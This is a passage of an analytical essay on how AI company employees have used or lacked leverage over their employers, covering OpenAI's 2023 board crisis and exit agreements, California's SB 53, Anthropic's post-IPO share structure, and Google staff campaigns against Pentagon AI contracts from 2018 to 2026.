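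Nadella had good reason to pay. He said hiring them was not his first choice, but losing them to competitors would have been worse. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports his testimony that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. So the directors could believe the offer even though it was expensive.

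Unlike a government with a stockpile of bombs, OpenAI also needed its staff every day. If nearly everyone had left, the board would still have controlled the trained models but had hardly anyone to run or improve them. Some customers were already approaching OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Cohere in case the trouble continued. Murati testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Bensinger and Babu (2026). Sutskever testified that he had reversed his vote because he feared the same thing, and called his decision "a Hail Mary".

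Signing the letter became safer as more people signed. The first signers risked dismissal by a board they had just insulted. Once 490 employees, almost two-thirds of the staff, had signed, the board could not fire them all without losing most of the company. By the time 738 had signed, or 96%, refusing to sign was more conspicuous than signing. The signers wrote only that they might leave for Microsoft, so any of them could still change their minds. This made the letter easier to sign but, by itself, made the threat less convincing.

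Some directors may not have minded losing the company. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a text in which Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want him in control of very advanced AI. Sutskever recalled a meeting where executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

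If directors took that view, the threat of ruin alone could not have moved them. But Microsoft's offer meant that the same people could continue the same work under Altman, outside the nonprofit's control, so letting OpenAI collapse would have achieved little for its mission. Toner's testimony supports this explanation. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports her saying that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board, "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner had some interest in stressing Microsoft's part, since the alternative was that the board had badly misjudged its own staff. But Nadella's account of why he made the offer fits hers.

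### Reluctance to join Microsoft

Many signers did not want the jobs they were threatening to take. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises Business Insider's interviews with current and former employees that December. One former employee called the threat a bluff. A current employee said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which had a reputation for being slow. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that it would make up for their lost equity. Nadella's $25 billion estimate suggests that Microsoft did intend to compensate them for it, but the employees had no contract guaranteeing this.

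The directors could not know how many employees were bluffing about moving to Microsoft. Employees who disliked Microsoft and were bluffing could still be ready to leave OpenAI, because they had other places to go. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of OpenAI's researchers, and one investor said that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had said he was willing to fund a new company under Altman and Brockman.

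Even so, the 738 signers wanted the board to believe that they might leave, and probably not all of them would have gone. The board was ready on Monday to test how many meant it. If it had held out another week, some signers might have stayed under Shear, particularly if Microsoft had been slow to put its promises in writing.

### Why employees signed

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. Within weeks, they were due to complete a tender offer, selling shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The Information reported that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, or possibly more. They had not yet sent the money when Altman was dismissed. Afterwards, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to go ahead, at least at that price, according to Clark, Holmes and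 Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged the sale "as good as dead" without Altman.

Business Insider reported that a typical employee received equity worth $2 million over four years on top of a salary of at least $300,000. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Departing employees also risked losing their equity if they refused to sign the exit agreements OpenAI used at the time. Gulf News reported that the tender offer went ahead after Altman's return and closed in early 2024 at the original valuation.

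Owning shares gave OpenAI's employees a reason to join the revolt, because they expected the company to regain its value if they won. In other cases, owning shares can discourage employees from protesting, because the protest would lower the company's value.

The leaders' financial stakes are a poorer guide to what they did. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI's valuation had risen about tenfold since November 2023, to $852 billion, so the same share would have been worth around $700 million at the time of the revolt. Sutskever still voted to dismiss Altman, and said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that he had no direct stake, only an indirect interest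 through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run.

Loyalty to Altman and Brockman best explains the first departures. Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered them anything. For many others, loyalty to their colleagues may have mattered more than loyalty to Altman. Employees posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Murati wanted Altman to stay even though she thought he had undermined her and set executives against one another.

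The board also gave employees little reason to trust it, since it never explained in any detail what Altman had done. The employees who signed the letter to the board wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Most of them presumably did not know that Murati, who was listed first among the signers, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Toner testified that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision. Toner said that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Some employees might have hesitated to sign if Murati had told them about her role. Sutskever, who had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, later called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced.

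Some employees told Business Insider that they felt pressure to sign. Hundreds had already posted hearts on social media in support of Altman, so anyone who stayed silent was easy to notice. Some of the pressure may also have come from outside the staff, because Shontell understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter.

These motives all favoured signing, so it is impossible to tell from the number of signatures which was strongest. The order of events suggests that loyalty moved the people who resigned on Friday, while money and distrust of the board were probably enough for most of those who signed on Monday. Peer pressure is most likely to have mattered among the last couple of hundred to sign. This is partly guesswork, because published accounts of why people signed come from only a few employees.

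### The staff's allies

OpenAI's staff forced out board members who had full legal authority over them, while none of the nuclear scientists managed to force out a government. But the staff acted on behalf of their chief executive and with the help of the company's largest investor. The nearest parallel is when senior staff at Los Alamos refused to work under Edward Teller, also with the support of the laboratory's director.

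Microsoft's help also gave it a say in the settlement. Altman consulted Nadella and his colleagues by text message about possible directors, and they rejected some of the names. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that he had opposed Diane Greene because of her ties to Google and Bing Gordon because of his ties to Amazon. He also said that Microsoft could have done nothing if OpenAI had ignored its views, and that none of the 13 or 14 people it suggested had joined the board at first. Microsoft's influence was therefore informal and limited, but the employees had no comparable role in choosing the directors.

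Employees who wanted to change Altman's policies would have been in a weaker position. If they had asked him to delay a profitable product, Microsoft would have had no obvious reason to offer them all jobs, and many of their colleagues would have had shares to protect. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, followed by Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling very powerful AI, and a handful of other safety staff. OpenAI disbanded Leike's team soon afterwards. The new board stood by Altman, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out, and most employees seemed content. The departures suggest that OpenAI could lose a few critics without much difficulty, but they do not directly test what a joint threat could have achieved, because these researchers did not organise one.

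The revolt is even weaker evidence about employees' leverage over a government. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's employees a way to continue their work without the nonprofit board, but no American company could have freed them from the American government's authority. OpenAI's 2026 military contract is a closer test because the customer was the state and the chief executive wanted the deal.

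## Pay, shares and the cost of leaving AI companies

The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 had a job offer that covered all of them. A researcher who leaves an AI company on their own has to find a new employer and may forfeit shares. Since 2023, higher offers from rival companies have made it easier for the most sought-after researchers to leave. But share prices have also risen, so many employees have more to lose if they leave or if their criticism damages the company.

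### The price of leaving

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few very senior recruits could expect that much. But the New York Times reported that summer that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down a four-year offer from Meta worth about $125 million. He accepted after Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, roughly doubled it.

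Most researchers never receive offers like these. More often, the new employer offers a replacement grant of shares to make up for the unvested equity a recruit loses by leaving. These grants make it cheaper to leave, but they usually vest over several years too, so the recruit is soon just as tied to the new company.

Competition also led OpenAI to loosen its vesting rules. New employees at technology companies normally have to stay for a minimum period, called a cliff, before any of their equity vests. OpenAI cut its cliff from a year to six months in April 2025 and, according to the Wall Street Journal, abolished it that December. A recruit who objects to something in the third month can now leave with a few shares instead of none. The newspaper also put OpenAI's average stock pay at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

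Employees have also had more chances to sell their shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic went public in an initial public offering (IPO) that closed on 20 November, in which investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders, not all of them employees, sold about $2 billion of stock in the offering, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Companies commonly bar staff from selling for some months after an IPO, but employees can then sell on any trading day without waiting for the company to arrange a sale.

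The companies' growth, by contrast, makes leaving more expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), at $965 billion in May 2026. Someone who joined in early 2025 with a four-year share grant would still have had most of it unvested in May 2026, when the shares were worth far more than when they were promised. A rival would have to replace the unvested shares at the new price.

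Repeating Microsoft's $25 billion offer of 2023 would also cost much more now. If unvested equity had grown as fast as OpenAI's valuation, a rescuer would need roughly $250 billion. This is a crude estimate, since a rescuer could offer less than full compensation or pay in its own shares. But few companies could credibly make such an offer over a weekend.

Money does not explain all movement between the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he had refused to match Meta's offers to individual employees because doing so would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues, and that many had turned Meta down. The same year, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The difference might reflect loyalty to Anthropic's stated mission or, equally, an expectation that its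 shares would rise. SignalFire also published its figures before most of Meta's bidding.

### Money, independence and policy

A departure puts pressure on a company to change a policy only if the company knows that a different policy would have kept the person. Neither Deitke's move to Meta nor Mira Murati's departure from OpenAI in September 2024 gave an employer a reason to change its policy. Murati said she wanted time and space for her own exploration, and then founded a company, Thinking Machines Lab. Two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, so moving in either direction evidently does little harm to a career.

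Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 over policy. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic within the month. Ilya Sutskever, who also left, is harder to classify because he both gained independence and acted on a view about how companies should develop AI. He founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence, a plan meant to free it from commercial pressure.

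Leaving over policy need not be a financial sacrifice either. A researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 over safety concerns would have done extremely well financially by November 2026. This makes the departure a weaker signal, because the old employer can tell itself that the researcher left for the money. It also makes such departures more likely, because researchers no longer have to choose between their principles and an income, as the three General Electric engineers had to in 1976.

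Some researchers with good alternatives stay and argue. Jakub Pachocki, who resigned from OpenAI within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023, returned and became its chief scientist. In September 2026 he published a post on the dangers of accelerating AI progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules. He may have been able to say this and keep his job because OpenAI would find him very hard to replace, and a junior researcher could not count on the same treatment.

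### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used its employees' shares to keep them quiet after they left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that departing employees received a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity.

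Employees who resign normally expect to give up only their unvested shares. OpenAI's terms also put vested shares at risk, often after the employee had resigned. The company could also exclude former employees from tender offers, and shares in an unlisted company are worth little to someone who can't sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign its exit agreement and expected to lose his equity as a result. The New York Times reported that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

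Altman wrote on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Because of this change, Kokotajlo did not lose the fortune in shares that he had risked.

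OpenAI gave way within a week, much faster than companies or governments did in most of the earlier cases. This was probably partly because the terms looked difficult to defend in court. OpenAI was also competing for recruits, who would have to trust that they could keep their shares. Current employees could support the change without any loss because it made everyone's equity safer. The dispute was therefore easy for staff to win, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if they asked for something that lowered the share price.

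Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who moved to Anthropic, disputed Altman's explanation, telling a court in 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice and how involved he was. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reports that Markov also came to see OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to benefiting all of humanity, as a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff. If he is right, OpenAI used its employees' loyalty to the mission without letting the mission restrain the company. Markov was by then working for a competitor, but his account of Altman's knowledge is consistent with the documents in Vox.

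### Former employees who spoke out

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI changed its policy, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibited criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

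All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former employees. Most of the signers who gave their names, including Kokotajlo, had already left. Leaving had made them freer to speak, as it had for some physicists in 1945, but they could no longer threaten to withdraw their work.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Most had worked on safety or policy, and four, including Kokotajlo, had signed the 2024 letter by name. They argued that OpenAI was abandoning the nonprofit control that had attracted them to the company. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

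Markov told Goldman that he had more to lose than to gain, and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. "A large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity", he said. Investors valued the company at $300 billion at the time. His case shows that owning shares doesn't always silence a critic. It is weaker evidence about the typical shareholder, because people who stayed silent to protect their savings had no reason to say so. He also worked at Anthropic, so his income did not depend on OpenAI.

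Less than two weeks after the brief, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than 20 other people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, names five people who took part in both the brief and the letter, so the two together involved sixteen former employees.

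The officials they had chosen, the attorneys general of two states, could withhold the approval OpenAI needed to restructure. The company had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion investment in full. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It completed a revised restructuring that October under an agreement with the attorneys general.

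The former employees' share of the credit is uncertain. A coalition of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also asked for intervention, and the attorneys general had their own duty to protect charitable assets. The brief did not decide Musk's lawsuit, which he lost because he sued too late. Still, the former employees were the only members of the coalition who could explain from experience what OpenAI's promises had meant to staff. The result may also be less secure than it looks. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that OpenAI might ask to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

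### Whistleblower law

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. The 2024 letter's signers considered this inadequate because many of the risks that worried them came from activities that no law yet regulated.

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest companies must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the company's response. An employee who wins a retaliation case can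 recover legal fees.

The protection is narrow in several ways:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models or sells them to the military may fall outside it.
- A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
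- Employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The act does not protect a disclosure to a newspaper.

Kokotajlo's general worry that OpenAI would not behave responsibly would probably not have qualified as a specific and substantial danger. The law makes it harder for a company to impose exit terms like OpenAI's on a safety researcher who goes to the authorities, but it can't protect that researcher's savings if the report lowers the share price. It also has little bearing on political disagreements, such as whether a company should sell AI to an army, because the sale may be lawful and pose no catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

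### Votes for employees

Shareholders in an ordinary company elect its directors, so employees who own a large part of it might be able to change its policy without threatening to leave. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in 2023. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, employees and outside investors other than Microsoft together owned about 47% of the business, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the business's directors.

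Anthropic has a more complicated system, which it set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. It has five classes of stock and offered only Class A to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares these classes with the arrangements at other founder-controlled companies.

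| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, public investors and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the single share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
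| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the single share | No | Elects a majority of the board |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the board's seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, and the founders' Class F share is enough to decide that vote. Anthropic designed the trust to keep the company to its public purpose, and the trust's power has grown in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for it to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

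The existing trustees, not the employees, appoint new trustees by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, according to Zinner. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders, sits on that committee. The trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, none of whom represented the staff.

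Employees with Class A shares can vote them, but Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. Together they hold roughly a tenth of the company but control more than half of the general vote. Even Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not in the group that holds the Class F share, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

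Before the IPO, ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Preferred shareholders, who were outside investors, elected a third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter. The new arrangement therefore reduced whatever influence employees had over the board through their ordinary shares.

Class A votes could matter again in two situations. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders left for 90 days. Anthropic's directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need several elections to replace all the directors they elect. Employees' votes would still compete with those of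 public investors, many of whom would presumably care more about profit.

Only employees hold Class E shares. Reuters reported in September, citing The Information, that the shares would give them tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these as votes on specified protections in the company's structure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

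If that reading is right, employees hold a kind of veto, because the founders would need their votes to override the trust. Before the IPO, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, according to Fortune, so some power over the trust has moved from investors to staff. That is more power than employees at most companies have. But they could use it only in a dispute between the founders and the trust, in which one side would be their employer. They have no comparable vote on military contracts, product releases or who runs the company.

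Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who could say no if Anthropic's commercial interests conflicted with its mission, and recalls that OpenAI's board failed to uphold its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The trust's directors could face the same difficulty, since they could lawfully dismiss Dario Amodei but would need enough staff to keep working. Class E gives employees no formal say in that decision, so their influence would come from threatening to leave.

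### Political giving

AI researchers and founders can use their wealth to put pressure on governments without going through an employer. They can pay for advertisements against a legislator, or make it known that they could. None of the scientists in the nuclear cases had that much money.

The largest sums have come from opponents of strict regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were the main early backers of Leading the Future, a political group that supports light national rules for AI in place of separate state laws. It reported raising $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

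On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's employees may well have agreed with the gift, but their managers decided to make it with the company's money, so it is better evidence of the company's political power than of its staff's.

Private fortunes could soon far exceed these sums. At the IPO price, each of Anthropic's seven founders held Class A shares worth about $20 billion, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together, the pledges would come to more than $110 billion. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion, into its Public Benefit Fund. Most of this money will presumably go to charitable work, which American law keeps separate from election campaigns. Even a small part of it could fund years of research and lobbying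 on AI policy.

This form of leverage is very unequal. A founder with $20 billion can influence an election alone, whereas an ordinary researcher has to pool money with hundreds of colleagues. This leverage also depends on the company's success. Donors who want laws to slow AI development are spending money that came from its rapid growth, and their remaining shares would lose value if the laws worked. Selling the shares first removes this conflict, which is another way tender offers and the IPO may free people to act.

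### Automation of research

Researchers at AI companies are trying to build systems that can do the researchers' jobs. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will fall behind its rivals if it fails. According to Kahn, OpenAI published an account in September 2026, around the time of Pachocki's post, of how it was using AI to speed up its research.

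A mass resignation would frighten a board less if it could rely on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In 2023 OpenAI's directors faced losing nearly everyone who could run the company's models. A small remaining staff with capable agents might keep the models running and continue some of the research. But agents that speed up research may still be unable to decide what to study next or recover from an unfamiliar failure. For now, losing almost the whole staff would probably still be a disaster.

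If automation continues, however, the researchers who remain could each become more valuable. Suppose 100 people directing agents come to do the work that once took 1,000. If one of them resigned, the company would lose 1% of its research direction instead of 0.1%. A rival with enough computing power would also gain more by hiring that person, since a small team could rebuild a research programme. Companies might therefore bid more for the most senior researchers even while hiring fewer people.

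That would leave fewer employees with leverage. A hundred people can agree on a joint threat more easily than a thousand, and each would know that the others mattered. But they would also be the employees with the most shares and the closest ties to management, and a company could afford to offer each of them a great deal to stay. A young researcher with strong objections and few shares would have much less to bargain with, because an AI agent might be able to do most of their work.

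## Google employees and military contracts, 2018–2026

Google employees have twice organised against AI contracts with the US military. In 2018 more than 3,000 of them opposed Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. In April 2026 about 600 opposed a classified agreement with the Pentagon, and Google signed it anyway. The employer and the customer were the same both times, so private employment alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

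### Project Maven

Project Maven used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones, partly to help the military choose targets. In April 2018 the protesters asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. Several employees resigned. Fortune (2018) reported that technology workers had also petitioned IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and that researchers critical of Google had pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon already had similar contracts.

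In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles and promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would still work with the armed forces in other areas, so the protesters did not get everything they had asked for. In October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might have conflicted with the new principles and it lacked some of the government certifications it needed.

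The protesters had leverage over Google but little over the Pentagon, which carried on with Maven using other contractors.

### Google's promises on weapons

The founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that now builds Google's main AI models, had obtained a stricter promise when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Demis Hassabis, who still runs it, the agreement said that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The founders could insist on this because Google wanted the company and they could refuse to sell. After the sale they had to trust Google to keep its word. Hassabis later tried to put DeepMind under a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Pichai refused.

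By 2024 some DeepMind staff thought Google was neglecting these commitments. In an internal letter, they asked for a review of how military clients used DeepMind's technology and a new body to oversee it. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that Google had taken no decisive action.

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing revised AI principles, which no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. Google would now judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant that Google still weighed harms as carefully as before, but employees could no longer point to a kind of work the company had promised to refuse.

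### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind in California, started a campaign in January 2026 after federal officers shot and killed two people. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, which employed the officers. By late February the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" terms, and he tried to keep Google from agreeing. The fullest public account of the campaign is Turner's own, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, and the managers he criticises might well describe the events differently.

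Turner expected little from petitions or mass resignations. Google had already ignored a large petition about its work for immigration agencies, and he doubted it would care if 100 ordinary research engineers left. He thought AI teams depended on a few people who were very hard to replace, and that ten of them, or perhaps just one, might be enough to change Pichai's mind. He also thought managers could easily split a group by offering its more senior members retention bonuses of $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would lose confidence and stay.

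Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who was roughly the company's 30th employee and had helped lead the work on Gemini, its main family of AI models. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. He reasoned that this already committed Dean to resign if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms. A public pledge might also have made a threat from Dean more credible, because backing down would have damaged his reputation.

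On 26 February Turner argued in DeepMind's discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic, which was resisting the terms. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He understood that Google disapproved of organising in large channels, so he noted their names and wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research had signed a petition asking Dean to fight for them. Several senior employees signalled they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

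Turner expected Pichai to answer objections with vague promises, so he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms that Dean could ask for instead:

- Google would not allow its AI to choose targets without human control or to profile people indiscriminately. It would allow uses such as missile defence.
- The chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts. Google's cloud division, which sells to the military, would have two of its seven seats.
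- The review body could delay a contract by no more than ten days.
- Google's leaders could overrule it, but a yearly report would tell all the company's AI staff that they had done so.

The review body could have made a bad contract slower and more embarrassing to sign, but it could not have blocked one. Turner also included demands he was prepared to drop, such as a right to take disputes to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

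According to Turner, experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal, but he could not get a decision on it. At a lunch on 17 March, he suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April, he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Members of their teams seemed enthusiastic but told him not to expect an answer for months, and the senior staff never gave him one. Throughout March, managers had been telling him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign.

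News broke on 27 April that Google had signed the agreement. Turner found out at 11.45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal, because Google had not announced it internally. He left on 9 June without another job.

Turner's theory about hard-to-replace people is still untested, because nobody has shown that Dean threatened to resign. Turner guesses that he did not, since a threat would have produced at least some binding limits in the contract, but this reasoning assumes that the theory is correct. Dean may have threatened to leave and failed to win such limits, or argued hard in private without making a threat.

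Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a company. Pichai tried to keep him, which supports Turner's view of how valuable he was. But no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon agreement, and Google has little reason to change a contract for someone who seems to have left for other reasons.

The people who are hardest to replace may also be the most reluctant to use their leverage. Someone like Dean has usually spent decades at the company and can influence many decisions by staying. He could reasonably have thought it wasteful to give that up over one contract, particularly if he expected to lose. Turner replies that such influence is worth little if it could not secure a single binding term in this agreement.

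### The agreement with the Pentagon

Shortly before Google signed, about 600 employees from DeepMind, the cloud division and other parts of the company sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers argued that only refusal could guarantee that Google would not be associated with harmful uses of its AI. Turner signed too, although he would have allowed some classified contracts.

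Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that it also contains wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they prevent a lawful use. He thought the terms gave the government more freedom than OpenAI's did, although OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

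| | AI principles, 2018 | AI principles, 2025 | Pentagon agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None whose main purpose is to injure people | No specific ban | AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (not binding) |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific ban | AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance (not binding) |
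| Who judges a particular use | Google | Google | The government, within the law |

American authorities can already legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. This could amount to mass surveillance, so the law is a weaker limit than it may sound.

Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue. Hassabis has argued that the company needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Managers also reassured staff that the military would have only "API access", meaning it would send requests to the model through an interface. Turner suspects that the model will run on servers inside the military's own network, where Google could not monitor it.

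Google still turns down some military work. It stopped bidding for a drone contract earlier in 2026, apparently after an ethics review. Turner accepts that the review had some effect, but points out that such a review can cover only the uses Google knows about. Under the classified agreement, nobody has to tell Google how the military uses Gemini.

### The Pentagon's memory of 2018

In March 2026, eight years after the Maven protest, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven under pressure from its employees, and some feared it might pull out again. An amicus brief supporting Anthropic, which Dean and other Google researchers had just signed, added to their concern. Turner had recruited Dean and several of the other signers, so he may have contributed to the delay.

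The hesitation was brief, since Google had signed by the end of April. It may even have worked against the protesters, because officials who fear that a supplier's staff will make it withdraw have good reason to demand terms that give the supplier no veto. However, no direct evidence shows that officials reasoned this way about Google, and they wanted the same terms from every AI company.

### Why Google gave way only in 2018

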